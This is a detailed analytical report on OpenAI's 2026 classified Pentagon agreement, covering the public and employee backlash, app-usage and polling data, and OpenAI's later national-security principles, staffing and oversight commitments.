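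- **The March sentences.** Axios reported on 3 March that nobody had formally signed them. Evans said in September that the signed agreement reflected the red lines, but he did not quote it.
- **Definitions.** A sentence defining "surveillance" could defeat Carson's imaginary lawyer or prove him right.
- **Priority.** The contract may specify whether the safety stack can block a lawful use.
- **Changes in the law.** A general clause could fix every cited law and policy at its February 2026 version.
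- **Intelligence agencies.** The Pentagon's assurance about the NSA could be a binding term or only a statement.
- **Oversight.** The 27 February document has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely.

The oversight section could turn out to be the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. The Intercept found nothing like it in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but the comparison is limited because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

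Mulligan told one critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." She may be right, and the Pentagon has good reason to hide what it is building and where. But an enemy would learn almost nothing from a definition of surveillance or a rule about which clause takes priority. Outside lawyers need those parts most, and the case for keeping them secret is weak.

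## What users, demonstrators and opinion surveys show

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the Pentagon agreement, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as they had on Friday. News outlets reported this as a 295% surge in uninstalls. The figure is an estimate from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that tracks app use. Its analyst Kara Lee published it in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), which also includes several less widely known figures that are more informative.

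### How many people is 295%?

Deletions vary from day to day, so a single Friday is a poor baseline. Lee also compared the four days from 28 February to 3 March with the previous 30 days and found that average daily uninstalls had tripled, an increase of 200%. Given the timing, the deal was almost certainly the main reason.

Sensor Tower did not publish how many people deleted the app. If 20,000 Americans delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day and that number triples for four days, OpenAI would lose 160,000 more users than usual. But 44% of American adults, well over 100 million people, said they used ChatGPT just before the deal, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The extra deletions would be about one user in 700, or one in 70 if the ordinary number is ten times higher.

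Lee reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday, and rose by another 480% on Monday to more than 5,000. These figures imply about 860 such reviews on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and only 50 on Friday, so the 775% surge amounted to fewer than 400 extra reviews. Monday's total is better evidence of anger, though a bad review takes little effort to post.

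Some of the other falls were also less dramatic than they sounded. New US downloads of ChatGPT dropped by 13% on Saturday, but they had risen by 14% on Friday, which left them at about Thursday's level. The number of Americans using the app also fell by 13% on Saturday, but part of that was probably an ordinary weekend dip, because Lee found a fall of only 2% from the previous week.

### Claude reaches first place

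Anthropic's Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that same Saturday and was still first a week later, with ChatGPT second, The Next Web reported. Claude had ranked 124th on 28 January. It rose more than 20 places in the last six days of its climb to first, so most of the climb apparently came before the dispute peaked.

Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, according to Lee. OpenAI did not announce its deal until Friday night, so most people who downloaded Claude on Friday were reacting to Anthropic's refusal or the publicity around it, not to anything OpenAI had done.

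These estimates are rough. Appfigures, another data firm, put Saturday's rise at 88% and estimated that Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads that day, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Sensor Tower dated this to Monday, but both firms agree that it was the first time Claude had done so.

Apple's chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so an app can take first place from a much larger one that most interested people already have. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's.

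### Did the effect last?

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed above the previous year's level, by 413% in March and 132% in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). But ChatGPT had many more users than a year earlier, so deletions would have risen even without a boycott.

The best monthly series comes from the analytics firm Apptopia, which estimates how many Americans open each chatbot app on a given day. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and the later briefs in the series give these shares of daily users among the leading apps:

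| Month | ChatGPT | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | – | Apptopia, March brief |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% | Apptopia, May brief |
| February | 42% | About 4% | Apptopia, March brief; Apptopia, April brief |
| March | 38.7% | 10% | Apptopia, April brief |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% | Apptopia, May brief |
| May | – | About 17% | Apptopia, June brief |
| July | – | 16.6% | Apptopia, September brief |
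| August | – | 14.4% | Apptopia, September brief |

ChatGPT's share was falling long before the deal. It fell by about 3.3 percentage points between January and February, and by 3.3 again between February and March. If the boycott had driven away a large part of ChatGPT's American users, the second drop should have been larger than the first.

Claude's gain is much clearer, with daily users up 167% in March alone. Most Claude users seem to have added it without giving up ChatGPT, since 65.8% of them also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers, but it found in July that people who used ChatGPT and then downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

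The Pentagon dispute's contribution to Claude's growth is hard to measure. The research group Epoch AI (2026) and the pollster Ipsos surveyed Americans chosen at random by address. The share who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% on 3–5 March to 4.4% ten days later, and was 4.3% in early April. Epoch AI warned that it could not attribute the rise to any event, and its first survey came after the boycott had begun. Claude's app share kept growing until about May, when the deal was no longer news, so people must have had other reasons to try it. The share then slipped, and by August monthly downloads were 57% below their March peak, though Claude's share was still more than three times its February level.

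Worldwide, ChatGPT kept growing. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in February, a billion in August and 1.2 billion in late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Those totals could hide a lasting loss in the United States, where ChatGPT's daily app users fell by 12% between January and May. But on the web, Google's Gemini gained the most from ChatGPT. Its share of visits to AI sites rose from under 9% in June 2025 to about 27% in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Google also supplies the Pentagon, so people who moved to Gemini were unlikely to be protesting against military AI.

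The boycott therefore seems to have hurt OpenAI mostly by introducing a lot of people to Anthropic's product.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott campaign, began before the Pentagon deal. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose coalition of activists and digital organisers started it after public records showed that Greg Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. These donations were separate from the couple's donation to Leading the Future. Futurism reported that the organisers also objected to the use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. People who joined in March may have been protesting against Trump as much as against military AI.

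QuitGPT's organisers told the newsletter psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that they wanted OpenAI's executives to stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs. They also wanted the company to bar the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it already bars both uses. But QuitGPT promised to end the boycott only once its demands were "met and verified", and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's limits while most of the contract is secret.

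Before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, the campaign to boycott ChatGPT claimed about 17,000 pledges from people who had cancelled their subscriptions or said they would. By early March it claimed more than 2.5 million participants. That total included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The total is therefore not a count of customers OpenAI lost.

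Others stated the claim more firmly when they repeated it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) described 2.5 million "signatures", and VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) stated that "millions of people responded to the call". TechRadar had warned that even the earlier figure was difficult to verify, and nobody is known to have checked the larger one. If all 2.5 million people had quit, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

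The campaign outlasted the news coverage. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman promoted it in Europe, and a spokesperson told The New Arab that students wanted to petition their universities to divest from OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, QuitGPT issued a new statement in June after reports that OpenAI had filed to go public.

### Chalk and robots

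On the weekend of the deal, people covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with chalk messages attacking it. The messages outside Anthropic's offices were mostly praise, Kahn reported. On Tuesday 3 March, the day Altman took questions from his staff about the signed contract, activists gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to promote QuitGPT, according to The American Bazaar. Three days later, demonstrators displayed "killer robots" in front of the Capitol in Washington to protest OpenAI's contract, according to a photo caption in The Intercept.

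None of these accounts gives an attendance figure. A handful of people can cover a pavement in chalk in an evening, and a few robots make a good photograph whether 20 or 2,000 people attend, so neither shows how large the protests were. The protests show little more than that some people outside the company cared enough to turn up.

### What Americans think of military AI

Pollsters asked about AI weapons, AI surveillance and Anthropic, but the published results of the most detailed polls from that period include no question about OpenAI's contract.

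On 25 February, two days before the deal, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 81% held this view. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them. Asked about AI-powered mass surveillance, 54% called it too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, and 30% called it necessary for safety.

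Earlier surveys had similar results. Gallup found in 2025 that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. In August that year, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reported that majorities in both parties supported an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

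These majorities did not necessarily oppose OpenAI's deal. The company announced red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons, so someone who held all these opinions could have welcomed the deal if they believed the company. The questions also leave out most military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which draws on an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, notes that worries about lethal autonomous weapons might apply to only a small part of military AI. People who object to a drone that picks its own targets may not mind a chatbot that drafts procurement papers.

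### Anthropic or the Pentagon?

Polls on the dispute itself come closer to the argument over OpenAI, because they asked who should set the limits.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | Choice offered | Company's side | Pentagon's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
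| Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March | US adults | Companies should be able to restrict military use, or the military should be able to use AI tools any way it wants | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | The company should decide, the two should compromise (23%), or the military should be able to use the technology anyway | 42% | 17% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | The same voters | Side with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47% | 31% |

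More respondents sided with the companies each time, but the margin varied considerably with the wording. When Morning Consult asked whether companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants something different, 67% said yes. Support dropped to 53% when the alternative was full military access "to ensure national security".

Advocacy groups got similar answers. Demand Progress commissioned a poll in which 66% of voters opposed requiring AI companies to give the government unlimited access to their models for analyzing Americans' personal data. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its president is Brad Carson, the former Army lawyer who turned against OpenAI's contract. Both groups campaign for the limits they asked about, so their numbers deserve some suspicion, though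 they don't differ greatly from the others.

The parties no longer agreed when asked who should set the limits. YouGov (2026) found that Democrats favoured, by 64% to 10%, letting companies restrict military use, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) claims that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures contradict this, with Republicans siding with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

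Trump's attack on Anthropic on 27 February may have influenced some Republicans' opinions. Two days earlier, 43% of Republicans had told Morning Consult that companies should be allowed to restrict their technology, compared with 24% in YouGov's poll in March. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the difference is only weak evidence of Trump's influence. At the time of the first poll, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

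Opinions also varied with people's views of AI in general. YouGov found that among people who expected AI to harm society, 52% sided with the companies and 18% with the military. Those who expected it to help were almost evenly split, with 45% for the military and 40% for the companies. Some of the apparent support for Anthropic's limits is probably a wish for less AI.

### Those who sided with the Pentagon

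Nobody polled people on whether they were glad that OpenAI took the contract. The nearest group is the 31% of voters who sided with Hegseth, some of whom explained their reasons to Change Research. One argued that Anthropic had accepted $200 million of public money and could not then dictate how the government used the technology. Another compared the company to a fork maker who forbids customers to eat right-handed. The comparison fails because Anthropic's restrictions were in the contract from the start, and the Pentagon asked to change them.

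Kahn reported that Altman, answering questions on X, was surprised that so many critics seemed to trust unelected technology executives over a government that answers to Congress and the voters. Altman said he was terrified of AI companies behaving as if they had "more power than the government", and also of the government deciding that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

Nobody elected Dario Amodei, but Anthropic's refusal took no power from the government, which found another supplier within hours. The public doesn't seem to share the trust in government that Altman wanted from his critics. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics board was the top choice, with 22%, and 25% weren't sure.

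### Questions from Congress

Senators questioned Altman in Washington on 12 March about surveillance and about AI's role in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, according to Inside Telecom's *Sam Altman Meets D.C. Lawmakers to Defend OpenAI’s Pentagon Partnership*.

On 23 March, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, announced an investigation into both the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic and OpenAI's contract (*Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk*, 2026). She wrote to Hegseth and Altman asking for answers by 6 April, but she could not subpoena either of them because her party was in the minority.

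Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that nothing in the agreement stopped the Pentagon from using OpenAI's tools with AI-enabled weapons in ways that threaten civilians, according to her office. The published clauses mostly support her argument, because OpenAI's red line on weapons concerns what directs them and does not restrict whom they hit. The contract does limit the Pentagon to lawful purposes, and the laws of war protect civilians, but those laws already bound the Pentagon before the agreement.

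She was still pressing the Pentagon in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), dated 2 July, which raised the department's regular purchases of commercial data that includes Americans' personal information. By then the Pentagon had announced classified agreements with other leading AI companies, so her questions no longer concerned OpenAI alone.

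## What OpenAI changed after the objections

In the six months after the classified deal, OpenAI tightened the contract's wording on surveillance, hired a human rights lead, published National Security Principles, and promised money to government bodies that oversee national-security work. It is hard to tell how much of this the objections caused, because the protest and the deal happened in the same week, and a company taking on classified military work would need more rules and more people to apply them even if nobody had complained.

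### How OpenAI wrote its principles

OpenAI published the principles on 8 July 2026. The only account of how it wrote them is its own, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company says it held listening sessions for employees and involved staff from teams including research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It also brought in David Kris, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division under Obama, to help with the process and give "his independent judgment".

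OpenAI has not said how many sessions it held, what employees asked for or which requests it turned down. Neither Kris nor any employee appears to have described the process publicly. The announcement leaves open whether Kris won large changes or approved a nearly finished draft.

In March, some employees had wanted independent lawyers to read the whole Pentagon contract. Kris had the right background to do this, but OpenAI describes him as helping to write a policy and does not say whether he read the contract.

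OpenAI said it published the principles because it was expanding its defensive work with the US and allied governments, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It didn't mention the protest. The month before, it had set up special access to its cyber tools for eight allied countries and some EU institutions. The expansion may well explain the date, but not why so much of the document is about targeting and domestic surveillance, the subjects of the argument in March, though any policy that covers the Pentagon would have to deal with them.

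OpenAI had already published a list of values for its national-security work in October 2024, but they were very general, such as using AI "for the common good".

### What the principles rule out

OpenAI set limits in four areas:

| Area | What OpenAI will not support | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Mass surveillance by a government of people within its own jurisdiction | Foreign intelligence, and domestic investigations under legal limits |
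| Decisions about individuals | AI that makes or automatically triggers a decision such as an arrest | AI that advises the official who decides |
| Force | Systems that take away "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force | Offensive operations and many targeting jobs |
| Law and oversight | Helping with war crimes, or using AI to evade legal limits and oversight | Lawful military and intelligence operations |

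The limit on decisions about individuals goes further than the published contract, which requires a person's approval only where an existing rule already requires it. Under the principles, OpenAI would refuse to support software that decides by itself whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest, even if no law forbade it. The limit is not entirely new, since OpenAI (2026) said in a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes national-security decisions without appropriate human review.

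In its surveillance limit, OpenAI says it will not support domestic uses that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then use those traits to disadvantage them, a restriction the published contract lacks. If an agency bought location data, worked out who attends a mosque and put those people on a watch list, a government lawyer could argue that the contract permits the search, but the watch list would clearly break the principles. The principles also cover foreign students and tourists in the United States, whom the contract's wording on "U.S. persons and nationals" may leave out. However, the general ban is on "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and critics had objected to the word "unconstrained" in February.

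OpenAI says the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work, but it has not shown that the Pentagon agreed to them. If OpenAI refused a lawful use because of the principles, the Pentagon might accuse it of breaking the contract.

On weapons, the principles are looser than OpenAI's public statement in February that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI now says it won't support systems that choose and attack targets by themselves unless there are "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. It adds that this does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must decide beforehand what type of target the system may attack, where, and for how long. A drone that hunts tanks by itself, which most people would call an autonomous weapon, could pass this test if a commander had confined it to one valley for six hours.

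OpenAI says the February restrictions still stand and are consistent with the principles. That could be true if the principles are a minimum for every government customer and the Pentagon contract is stricter. But the principles are also the best published guide to how OpenAI interprets its red line, and they suggest a narrower one than it announced.

OpenAI's wording had been moving towards the Pentagon's for some time. At a conference in April, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy and a former senior Pentagon official, spoke of teaching analysts and service members to apply what the Pentagon calls appropriate human judgment. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI could be "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle". The Pentagon does not define "appropriate". OpenAI is somewhat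 more specific, saying that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal" and warning that reviewers may defer to the machine or have too little time to check it.

OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between offensive and defensive work, arguing that the same capability can serve either. This is reasonable, since software that finds missile launchers can protect a city or prepare an attack on one. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's leaders had answered staff complaints about Anduril by saying that the work covered only defensive systems. Shoker suspected that companies use such labels to "dampen employee and public criticism". The new position is more candid, but employees who were reassured in 2024 that the work was defensive can no longer expect future projects to be.

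### A system that proposes targets

Suppose a military headquarters uses an OpenAI model to read intelligence reports and propose targets. An officer approves or rejects each target, and another unit fires on those approved. The February red line on autonomous weapons doesn't prohibit this, because a person decides on every strike.

OpenAI wrote in its principles that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", but that systems performing critical targeting functions need "heightened scrutiny". Its reviewers should consider the system's role in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it.

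Whether the officer can manage it depends largely on the pace. If the model proposes 20 targets in an eight-hour shift, the officer has 24 minutes for each, enough to examine the evidence and ask about civilians nearby. If it proposes 600, the officer has 48 seconds for each, and approval becomes a formality, as it reportedly did for the operators of Israel's Lavender system. OpenAI should reject the 600-target version, given its warning about reviewers who "lack the bandwidth" to assess a system's output. But it has set no minimum time per target, so it could accept or reject a version with 100 targets, which would allow just under five minutes for each.

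The pace could also change after OpenAI approves the system. A headquarters might propose 20 targets a day in a quiet month and 600 in the first week of a war. OpenAI might not notice, because it accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". It wants government overseers to monitor high-risk deployments instead, using tools such as audit logs where the risk justifies them. An inspector could spot the increase in those logs, but perhaps only after many of the strikes had happened.

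OpenAI might also never review the use. Its text mentions reviewing "systems intended for targeting", but an analyst could paste reports into a general-purpose model and ask for a ranked list. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses a request to prioritise targets for drone strikes. It is not publicly known whether the model on the classified networks also refuses.

### Who will see the "case law"

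OpenAI says it will have "a set process" for applying the principles and will document its decisions. It compares this to common law, in which judges follow earlier rulings, and expects to build up "case law". If it turned down the 600-target system, for example, the next team with a similar proposal would have some idea of what OpenAI would reject.

This could partly answer Shoker's complaint that vague rules let executives approve whatever they like later. Executives would find it awkward to approve a system much like one they had rejected if their employees could read both decisions.

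But OpenAI has promised to share the precedents only "with the company", not the public, and only as far as its legal and security obligations allow. Employees without security clearances presumably won't see decisions about classified uses, the decisions staff were most worried about. OpenAI also said it would communicate changes to the principles "directly", but didn't say to whom.

The comparison with common law is rather generous to OpenAI, because courts usually publish their rulings, hear both sides and let the loser appeal. OpenAI will judge its own business opportunities, and it has not said that anyone will argue against them. None of its decisions under the principles appears to be public so far.

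### Sarah Yager's job

In June 2026 Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead. She had been Washington director of Human Rights Watch, which had criticised the Pentagon's vague standard of "appropriate" human judgment. Before that she was the first senior adviser on human rights in the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and she ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict for nearly a decade, according to the University of Colorado's *Sarah Yager*.

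According to *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI approached Yager shortly after it signed the classified deal. Yager told a conference in October that she did not agree at once because she suspected the job might be what her interviewer called a "branding exercise". She first talked to employees, especially younger ones, whom she described as "very worried about what they are creating". After that, she felt compelled to see whether she could make a difference. Her remark is a rare description of staff opinion from someone who asked around, though she didn't say how many people were worried or whether military work was what worried them.

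Yager said that what the military will do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night", and that she also worried about autonomous weapons. Forlini mentions a September CNN report that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of an inaccurate AI-generated intelligence report. She does not say whose model generated the intelligence report.

The most concrete change Yager described was a new kind of testing, which she said nobody had done before. She brought in international experts "to literally sit at keyboards" and enter prompts about very high-stakes military situations. Engineers then adjusted the models, aiming for appropriate answers on basic international agreements such as the Geneva Conventions. For example, an expert might ask about attacking a hospital that the enemy is using to store weapons, and check whether the model's answer includes the rule that the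 attacker must normally give a warning first.

If her account is right, OpenAI changed the models themselves as a result of the testing, which goes further than a statement of principles. But OpenAI has not published the prompts or the results, and it is unclear whether the models on classified networks include the changes.

It is also unclear how much power Yager has. The advertisement for her job, OpenAI's *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)* (2026), dated 28 April, placed the post in OpenAI for Government, the team that works with government customers. OpenAI wrote that the person hired would develop criteria for high-risk military and intelligence uses and "support leadership in making informed decisions", but did not mention any power to block a deployment. Job advertisements don't list everything, but it would be strange to leave out a veto. Being in that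 team puts Yager close to the decisions, and among colleagues whose success depends on winning government work.

According to the advertisement, the criteria should reduce "reliance on ad hoc or case-by-case judgments". So OpenAI apparently still lacked settled criteria for judging such uses two months after signing the classified deal.

By July 2024, long before the deal, OpenAI was advertising for a "Human Rights Lead" in its Global Affairs team. That person would have reported on the company's human rights performance to the public and senior leaders, and kept an "accessible database" of AI's effects on human rights. The 2026 advertisement included neither task and focused much more on military work.

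### Did the objections have an effect?

The 2 March amendment on surveillance is the only change that the objections can be shown to have caused. Axios reported that Altman approached Emil Michael to rework the contract after the backlash and explained the new language by saying "there was so much focus on this". But lawyers, journalists, customers and employees were all complaining at once, so it is impossible to say how much the employees contributed.

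The objections probably contributed to Yager's appointment, if only by making the vacancy more urgent, but the evidence for this is weaker. The timing suggests that the events of February prompted the appointment, and a company under attack over surveillance and killing has an obvious reason to hire someone from Human Rights Watch. However, the 2024 advertisement shows that the idea was older, and the classified deal might have revived it even without any protest.

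There is hardly any direct evidence that the objections shaped the principles. Management held listening sessions, so it presumably wanted to know what employees thought. The principles also deal with officers who rubber-stamp a machine's targets, a problem that critics had raised in March. But Kris would have known about that problem anyway, and nobody has traced a sentence of the principles to an employee's objection. OpenAI attributes its change of approach to advances in AI, better safeguards and new threats. It doesn't mention the protest, but companies rarely credit protesters, so the omission is weak evidence that the protest had no effect.

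The principles led OpenAI to promise money for oversight. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026) commits $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to government bodies that oversee national-security work. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let reviewers reconstruct how AI influenced a decision. The tools could be quite useful to inspectors who would otherwise read logs by hand, but only authorised officials will see the inspectors' findings. The $5 million is 2.5% of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract.

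Apart from the March amendment, the changes look more like procedures than limits, and OpenAI's military work grew alongside them. ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil in August. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll to advise on modernising national security. Driscoll had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months earlier, after promoting cheap battlefield drones in that role. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, called the appointment "a continuation of their trend" of hiring important officials to win government business (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

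Most of the objectors never asked OpenAI to do less for the military, so the growth of that work does not show that they failed. The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted limits on domestic surveillance and on killing without human oversight. They got a better contract and some further promises on surveillance, and a policy on killing that lets a machine choose individual targets within bounds that people have set.

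Procedures can become limits if someone uses them to refuse a customer. OpenAI says it has done this once, when it rejected the Pentagon's request for models with "minimal refusal rates". But both sides signed that version of the contract almost three weeks before the open letter, so if OpenAI's account is true, it refused without public pressure. No similar refusal under the July principles is known.

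Some of the safeguards OpenAI advertised in February were also slow to appear. More than ten weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its letter to Amnesty that it "will incorporate technical guardrails" and that embedded staff "will provide oversight". This may only mean that the classified deployment was not yet running. OpenAI also said it would work with the Pentagon to correct any violations it found, a milder response than ending the contract, which it had said in February it could do.

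Legislation would be firmer than any of this, since neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon could change it alone. In July, OpenAI said it supported legislative efforts to regulate some of the highest-risk military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it did not name a bill. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which uses the company wanted Congress to write safeguards for.

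## Whether military work fits a mission to benefit all of humanity

On the night he announced the classified deal, Altman wrote that OpenAI remained "committed to serve all of humanity as best we can", Kotaku reported. He was alluding to the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

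OpenAI's mission, founding announcement and Charter don't mention armies. The company's military ban was in its usage policy, so it didn't break an explicit promise in its mission when it began supplying the Pentagon. Critics think it broke an implied one, because a company with a duty to everyone shouldn't help one country spy on or fight others.

### What OpenAI promised, and to whom

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) set out to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It planned to share any patents with the world and wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the end of that phrase as "as is possible safely", so OpenAI seems to have removed the word "safely" later. The older wording helps the company's defenders a little, because it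 suggests the founders already thought some ways of spreading AI could be dangerous.

OpenAI's announcement did not favour any country. When an interviewer pressed Altman that year on why he wanted to share the technology globally instead of keeping it under American control, Altman asked how anyone could decide whether a single owner should be "Google or the U.S. government or the Chinese government or ISIS". Sam Biddle of The Intercept quotes this answer in *Whose National Security?* (2025), which makes the main published case that OpenAI has abandoned its original outlook.

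OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to put somebody else's interests ahead of its own. OpenAI also promised not to enable uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". That promise doesn't clearly rule out military work. A missile harms particular people, which isn't obviously the same as harming humanity, and "unduly" implies that some concentration of power is acceptable.

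OpenAI was more specific about competition. It feared that developers would race to build AGI without taking proper care, so it committed to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

Countries became much more prominent in OpenAI's public statements in 2024. In July, Altman called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). In October, OpenAI described supporting American and allied AI efforts as "essential to our mission". In March 2025, it sent the White House proposals that opened with President Trump's order on enhancing "America's global dominance". Biddle reports that the company asked Trump to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

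Biddle also noticed that the word "humanity" never appears in those proposals. The omission is revealing, but the opening quotation includes "human flourishing" as one purpose of American dominance, and a company petitioning a nationalist president will naturally talk about the nation. Two months later, in its plan for working with other countries, OpenAI again began with its mission to benefit all of humanity. One of the three principles it then listed was to build an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI".

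OpenAI also began to describe more loosely who should benefit. It wrote in October 2024 that it was building AI for "the most people possible", and a year later OpenAI (2025) told the White House that America's lead would ensure that AI benefited "as many people as possible". A policy could arguably meet that standard while leaving hundreds of millions of people worse off. But this was probably just careless drafting, because OpenAI never replaced the official mission and, when it reorganised its business in 2025, described itself as "dedicated to that same mission".

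In April 2026, two months after the classified deal, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission but left out the Charter's sentence about fiduciary duty. Altman warned that "a small handful of companies" might end up controlling superintelligence, and wanted key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes. He didn't mention the danger that a government might gain too much power. According to The Decoder, the principles were probably in part an indirect reply to criticism of the Pentagon deal.

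OpenAI addressed that danger in its July principles for national-security work, acknowledging that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power". It also wrote that "Our duty is to all of humanity", this time without the words "primary" and "fiduciary". A few lines earlier, it gave the United States "a distinctive role", partly because the country is OpenAI's home and partly because America and its allies have been the main counterweight to authoritarian states.

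### The argument for supplying democracies

OpenAI's case that military work fits the mission comes down to a few steps:

1. Advanced AI will shift power between states.
2. Humanity is better off if democracies hold that power than if authoritarian states do.
3. Democracies can't hold it without access to the best AI, including for national security.
4. So supplying their armed forces serves humanity.

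Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that AI will shift power between states. A better objection is that AI companies help cause the shift they warn about. If the Pentagon gets better models, China has more reason to hurry, and OpenAI feared a hurried race in its Charter. Biddle accuses the company of urging Washington "to divide the world into camps". OpenAI could reply that China will build military AI whatever one American company does. That is probably true, but any competitor in a race can make the same argument about its rivals.

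The claim about democracies is plausible in general, but OpenAI needs it to be true of its customer, the US government. Altman called the government "an institution that does its best to follow law and policy". Gizmodo responded by citing past surveillance scandals and the Trump administration's strikes on boats in the Caribbean, which the American Civil Liberties Union says appear to meet the definition of a war crime. Biddle complained that OpenAI had left "democratic values" largely undefined "beyond their American-ness".

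OpenAI has since partly answered Biddle. In July it listed qualities it would look for in allied governments, such as protection of individual rights and meaningful oversight, and said that "sustained or systemic misalignment" could lead it to suspend or end a partnership. It did not say what the United States would have to do to be considered misaligned.

Democratic accountability, OpenAI's main reason for trusting democratic governments, protects foreigners much less than it protects Americans. Elections make a government answer to its own voters, and about 96% of people live outside the United States. A family in another country that loses its home to a mistaken American airstrike can't vote the officials responsible out of office. Foreigners still get some protection from a free press, independent courts and groups such as Human Rights Watch, which dictatorships mostly silence, so they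 are probably safer if democracies have the better weapons.

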